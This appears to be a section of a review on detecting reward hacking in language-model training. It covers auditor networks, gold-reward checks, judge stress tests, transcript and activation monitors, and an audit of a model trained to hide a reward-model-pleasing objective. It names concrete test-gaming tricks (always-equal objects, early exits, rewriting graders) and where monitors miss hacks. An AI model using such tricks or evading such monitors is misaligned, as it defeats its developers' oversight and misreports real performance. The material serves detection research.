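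A reward model's flaws are harder to list, since they often involve fluent text. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the Hacker, to search for them. The Hacker earns reward for scoring highly with a fixed reward model and for avoiding detection by a second network, the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. It keeps learning from the Hacker's new outputs, so the Hacker has to keep finding new exploits.

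The Auditor needs examples of bad answers, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good. Beigi and colleagues therefore compare each one with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and select by

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer, in the reward model's activations, matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If $G$ is 2, an answer with $C = 0.9$ gets 0.2 and one with $C = 0.2$ gets 1.6. The second is more suspicious because its high score comes with a change in activations less like the preferred answer's.

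During the real training run, the reward is multiplied by the Auditor's estimate raised to a power, usually 2. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, half of them exploits, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With the Auditor's average scores and a power of 2, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.71 for a genuine answer and 0.04 for an exploit.

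Using the Auditor reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. With a Llama model trained on coding tasks, ordinary PPO raised the share of answers that gamed the tests from 3.8 to 56.9 percent. With the Auditor, the share was 18.4 percent, and accuracy on held-out tests was slightly higher than with ordinary PPO.

On code, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.84 for the Auditor, along with error rates of 5.6 percent on one kind of answer and 5.2 percent on the other. Error rates that low imply an AUROC of at least 0.89, so the two results must come from different sets of answers.

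An Auditor trained on sycophancy could also detect length padding, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, and Beigi and colleagues say it may not catch failures that come from the preference data. If people prefer flattery, the Auditor's examples of genuine answers may contain flattery.

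### Checking a run against a trusted measure

The most direct check during training is to score a sample of the policy's outputs with the gold reward at regular intervals. In coding runs from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), the pass rate on the training tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

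True performance can diverge from the proxy in less obvious ways. In the Hacker and Auditor experiments, true performance on code collapsed suddenly, but with length bias it peaked early and then declined. With sycophancy, it tracked the proxy for much of the run before the two separated. A few good checks early in training are therefore weak evidence of what will happen later.

How often to check for a hack depends on how fast it can spread. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs with a planted bias, the share of answers containing the rewarded phrases rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. Checking every 50 steps could miss that whole rise, while checking every 10 steps would put at least one check within it. Mahmoud and colleagues ran their panel of expensive judges every 25 steps.

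Each check also needs enough outputs. With 200 answers and an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between two checks is about 5 points, so a drop of less than 10 points could be chance. Checking only outputs that the proxy accepted is more efficient. If 5 percent of them are hacks, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If 1 percent are hacks, the same chance requires a sample of about 300.

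Without a gold reward, developers can search the training logs for features that suddenly become common, as the agent built by Wang and colleagues does. They can also test what the judge is responding to. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each output in two ways. One set of rewrites changes the format but keeps the content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. The other changes the content but keeps the format. If $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_c$ are the average drops in the judge's score, the test statistic is

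$$G = \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta_f + \Delta_c}.$$

This $G$ is unrelated to the one above, and the paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In one example, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. The drops were 0.08 and 0.15, so $G$ is 0.35. The judge gave a repetitive answer full of headers and bullet points 8.2, but people gave it only 5.1. The drops were 0.31 and −0.12, so $G$ is 1.6. The paper says $G$ lies between 0 and 1. This isn't true when one of the drops is negative, but $G$ still separates the two answers.

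Akter and colleagues combined this test with two others, one for invalid reasoning and one for falling agreement between the judge and people. When they trained models to summarise posts with GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and people's fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the system raised an alarm at the fourth. Across their experiments, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before the rate at which people preferred the trained model's answers fell below 50%. The system relies partly on human ratings, which a developer would have to keep collecting.

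The paper's main result is that 74.2 percent of the system's flags were right and that it caught 78.6 percent of the hacks that people had identified. Both figures match the best of eight combinations of task and judge, but the unweighted averages over all eight are 72 and 76 percent. The rewriting test raised the combined F1 score, which balances the share of flags that are right against the share of hacks caught, by only a moderate amount, from 0.694 to 0.734.

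### Signs before the hacking shows

A gold check finds hacks only after the policy has started writing them. Beigi and colleagues looked for earlier signs while training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems. The policy could cheat on the training tests by using an object that equals everything, exiting early, or changing the test configuration.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the training tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether it would pass the tests and how it might exploit them. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

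Good answers about correctness became common first, at about step 27. Predictions about the tests followed at about step 47 and explanations of the exploit at about step 103. The warning score reached 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25 percent near step 164. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so this lead has not been tested as a forecast for new runs.

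The warning score and the current hacking rate together predicted later hacking better than the current rate alone. Among checkpoints where less than 5 percent of outputs were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5 percent for those with low warning scores and 37 percent for those with high scores.

The researchers also found related signals in the model's activations a few steps before they appeared in its answers. About a third of the exploit explanations elicited by direct questions were missing from the model's chain of thought, so a monitor reading only that would have missed them.

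But a high score doesn't mean that a model is currently hacking. At about step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the gold reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, while the warning score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests, the rate returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, whereas reaching that rate had taken 164 steps the first time. The score seems to measure whether the model can exploit the tests, which still matters if a later training stage has similar flaws. But building the set of questions requires examples of known hacks, and the study covers only these three.

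### Monitors that read transcripts

The simplest way to examine finished outputs is to give another language model the transcript and ask whether it contains reward hacking. RH-Detect is the broadest test of such monitors so far. Quan and colleagues assembled it from eleven public datasets. Its 92,761 entries cover six categories of behaviour, from padding an answer to rewriting the code that grades it.

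Six inexpensive models were tested as monitors on 5,021 outputs, about half of them hacks, from six of the datasets. Each monitor received a fixed prompt and no extra training, and estimated the probability that an output was a hack. An estimate of 50 percent or more counted as a flag. Two of the datasets contain agents that use tools over many turns. These are MALT, from METR, and TRACE, a set of coding transcripts from the company Patronus.

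| Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

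(The false-positive rate is the share of honest outputs that a monitor flags. Grok's provider withdrew it before the researchers could run it on MALT. Its results therefore cover only the other five datasets, and the researchers left it out of the comparison in the last two columns.)

The four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the tool-use transcripts. Quan and colleagues caution that these transcripts also differ in length, kind of hack and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. Still, developers of coding agents most need to monitor long transcripts of agents using tools.

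Accuracy also depended on the kind of hack. The same four monitors were right on 98 to 100 percent of reward-tampering examples, where the hack typically replaces the check with one that always passes. They were right on 54 to 72 percent of outputs that interfered with the test environment, though this category had at most 43 examples.

Showing a monitor the model's reasoning doesn't always help. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found that it helped, and in RH-Detect, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 on a sample of 800 outputs. But removing it raised a smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, perhaps because the extra text, or the justifications in it, misled the weaker monitor.

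### How many flags are right?

In RH-Detect, about half the outputs are hacks. In an ordinary training run the share may be much smaller, and most flags can then be wrong even with an accurate monitor. If a fraction $\pi$ of outputs are hacks, and a monitor flags a fraction $t$ of hacks and a fraction $f$ of honest outputs, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

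The benchmark's results imply that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite catches about 89 percent of hacks. If it read 10,000 outputs, of which 100 were hacks, it would flag 89 of the hacks and 2.2 percent of the 9,900 honest outputs, or about 218. Only 89 of its 307 flags, or 29 percent, would be correct.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases, again with a hack rate of 1 percent. The catch rates, and both rates for tool use, are estimated from the benchmark's published accuracies and class sizes.

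| Monitor and data | Hacks caught | Honest outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, all six datasets | 89% | 2.2% | 29% |
| Qwen Flash, all six datasets | 90% | 3.5% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Nano, all six datasets | 85% | 35.3% | 2% |
| Gemini, MALT and TRACE | 66% | 1.2% | 35% |
| Qwen Flash, MALT and TRACE | 70% | 9.6% | 7% |

Qwen Flash and Gemini have almost equal AUROC and overall accuracy, but on tool-use transcripts Qwen Flash produces nearly eight times as many false alarms. Gemini's lower accuracy there comes entirely from missed hacks. A developer with limited time to review flags would much prefer Gemini, but would still miss a third of the hacks.

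At this base rate, the false-positive rate has to be below about 0.9 percent for at least half the flags to be right. Raising the threshold for a flag lowers the false-positive rate but also increases the number of missed hacks. A second, more careful check of the flagged outputs may be better, since reviewing 307 outputs takes much less work than reviewing 10,000.

The same correction applies to the stress test for judges. It caught 78.6 percent of the outputs that gamed the judge and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the rest. In its data, people had identified 17 percent of outputs as gaming the judge. If that share were 1 percent and both rates stayed the same, only 11 percent of its flags would be correct.

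Monitors are easier to compare at the same false-positive rate. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compare them this way in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. The models they studied first learned a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and were then trained in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They tested these models on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any program that passes must be a hack. The monitors were three Claude models, each with its threshold set to flag 2 percent of honest passes.

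The monitors caught most hacks on short programming problems. The smallest monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse when it couldn't see the reasoning. It caught 86 percent of hacks by a model without the rule training but only 61 percent of hacks by models with it. If 1 percent of solutions were hacks, 30 percent of its flags would be correct for the model without the training and 24 percent for the models with it.

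On larger software-repair tasks, all three monitors caught fewer hacks by the models with rule training. Most of the difference came from which tasks each model hacked, since the monitors did about equally well across models on the 70 tasks that every model hacked. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the models with rule training had learned to disguise their hacks. Showing the monitors the models' reasoning made no difference to how well the two larger monitors did.

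The 2 percent false-positive rate is approximate. On the short problems, Khursheed and colleagues set each threshold using 187 honest passes, so it depends on about four transcripts. Those passes also came from the models before they learned to hack, and the rate could have changed during training.

### Activations and truncated reasoning

A monitor can also use information that isn't in the text, such as the model's internal activations. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three open models on School of Reward Hacks and separate copies on ordinary instructions. They passed the activations of both versions through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using only a few active features at a time, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart at each word. The monitor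 averaged the classifier's estimates over the whole answer.

The monitor flagged more outputs when hacks made up more of a model's training data, including in models fine-tuned on mixtures it was not trained on. On models with some hacks in their training data, its F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, measured against GPT-4o's judgements. When hacks are common, a monitor can get a high F1 score without much skill. For example, if 80 percent of outputs are hacks, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.89.

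The classifier may partly detect the effects of fine-tuning on that dataset rather than hacking itself, because its labels recorded which version of the model had written an answer, not whether the answer was a hack. Wilhelm and colleagues also trained the models to imitate hacks, and hacks learned through reinforcement learning may look different.

In Llama models, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then weakened, while in Qwen models it grew towards the end. A monitor that stops a suspicious answer partway through would therefore need separate calibration for each model family. It would also need access to the model's activations.

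*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2026) proposes a test of how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. The method, TRACE, is unrelated to the Patronus dataset of the same name. The tester cuts off a chain of thought at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and checks how often the answer earns the reward. A model that works out a problem should need most of its reasoning, while one that copies a leaked answer can succeed almost at once.

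In an invented example, a tester cuts the reasoning at the start, at each quarter and at the end. An honest solver might earn the reward 5, 10, 30, 70 and 95 percent of the time, an average of 42 percent. A model using a shortcut might earn it 60, 90, 95, 95 and 95 percent of the time, an average of 87 percent. The test requires the proxy grader and control over the model's reasoning, but no gold reward. It could detect a shortcut that the written reasoning never mentions.

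A model may also earn an early reward without hacking, because it may know the answer to an easy question without reasoning. Comparing its result with the starting model's on the same question would help tell this apart from hacking. A model that spends most of its reasoning looking for a flaw in the tests could also look much like one that solves the task legitimately.

### Auditing a model for a hidden habit

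The methods so far look for individual hacks or flaws. An audit checks whether a model has a general tendency to do whatever its grader rewards. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such a tendency without knowing what to look for (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

One team created the model by first training it on invented articles, memos and chat logs claiming that reward models make 52 particular mistakes, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate or penalising advice to see a doctor. The team then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reward behaviour that exploited 47 of these mistakes. Finally, it trained the model not to reveal this when questioned.

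The model also began to exploit the other five mistakes, although training had never rewarded this. When it read a news article about a new mistake, such as a preference for unnecessary code blocks, it exploited that one too. Unlike an ordinary reward hacker, which repeats what earned a reward during training, this model had learned the broader habit of doing what it believed reward models prefer. Marks and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of a hidden objective.

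Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective.

All the successful teams found the few training documents that described the reward models' mistakes. Some searched the data with a sparse autoencoder, looking for features that were unusually active on those documents. Others questioned the model aggressively to make it reveal what it had learned. The fastest team used the autoencoder, but a simpler search for texts with similar meanings could have found the same documents.

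The exercise shows that auditors can find a hidden habit when the data contains an explicit explanation of it. No such explanation exists for a policy that learns to write "{", and its training data may consist only of maths problems. The model was also harder to question than an ordinary one because it was trained to hide its objective. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background, so the result is weak evidence about which method is best.

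### What goes undetected

Most of these methods start from known hacks. The Auditor trained on sycophancy was nearly useless on code, and the early warning score uses programs with known exploits. Quan and colleagues tested this limitation by fine-tuning a small Qwen model as a detector. Its AUROC reached 0.997 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. When the researchers left School of Reward Hacks out of training and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.729, below the 0.869 the model achieved without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped on most of the other left-out datasets, so the detectors learned something general, but a developer can't tell in advance how well one will recognise a new hack.

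A catch rate also counts only labelled hacks. If GPT-4o supplies the labels and misses a hack, a detector that also misses it is scored as correct, and if the detector flags it, the flag counts as a false positive.

Shared mistakes matter even more during training, because the policy learns the hacks that the judge accepts. Suppose that, out of 100 possible hacks, the judge accepts 10 and a monitor catches 90. The monitor should miss about one of the 10 hacks that training can reward if its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, but it misses all 10 if they make the same mistakes. In both cases, it catches 90 percent of the hacks on a benchmark containing all 100.

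One defence against reward hacking looks for disagreement between reward models. Beigi and colleagues found that 36.4 percent of a Llama model's coding answers still gamed the tests under this defence, twice as many as under their own method. They argue that the reward models shared biases from the same training data. A monitor from a different model family may help, but Zhao and colleagues found that judges from several families accepted the same empty phrases. An answer key, a complete set of tests or an expert's check is more likely to catch what a judge and a similar monitor both miss.
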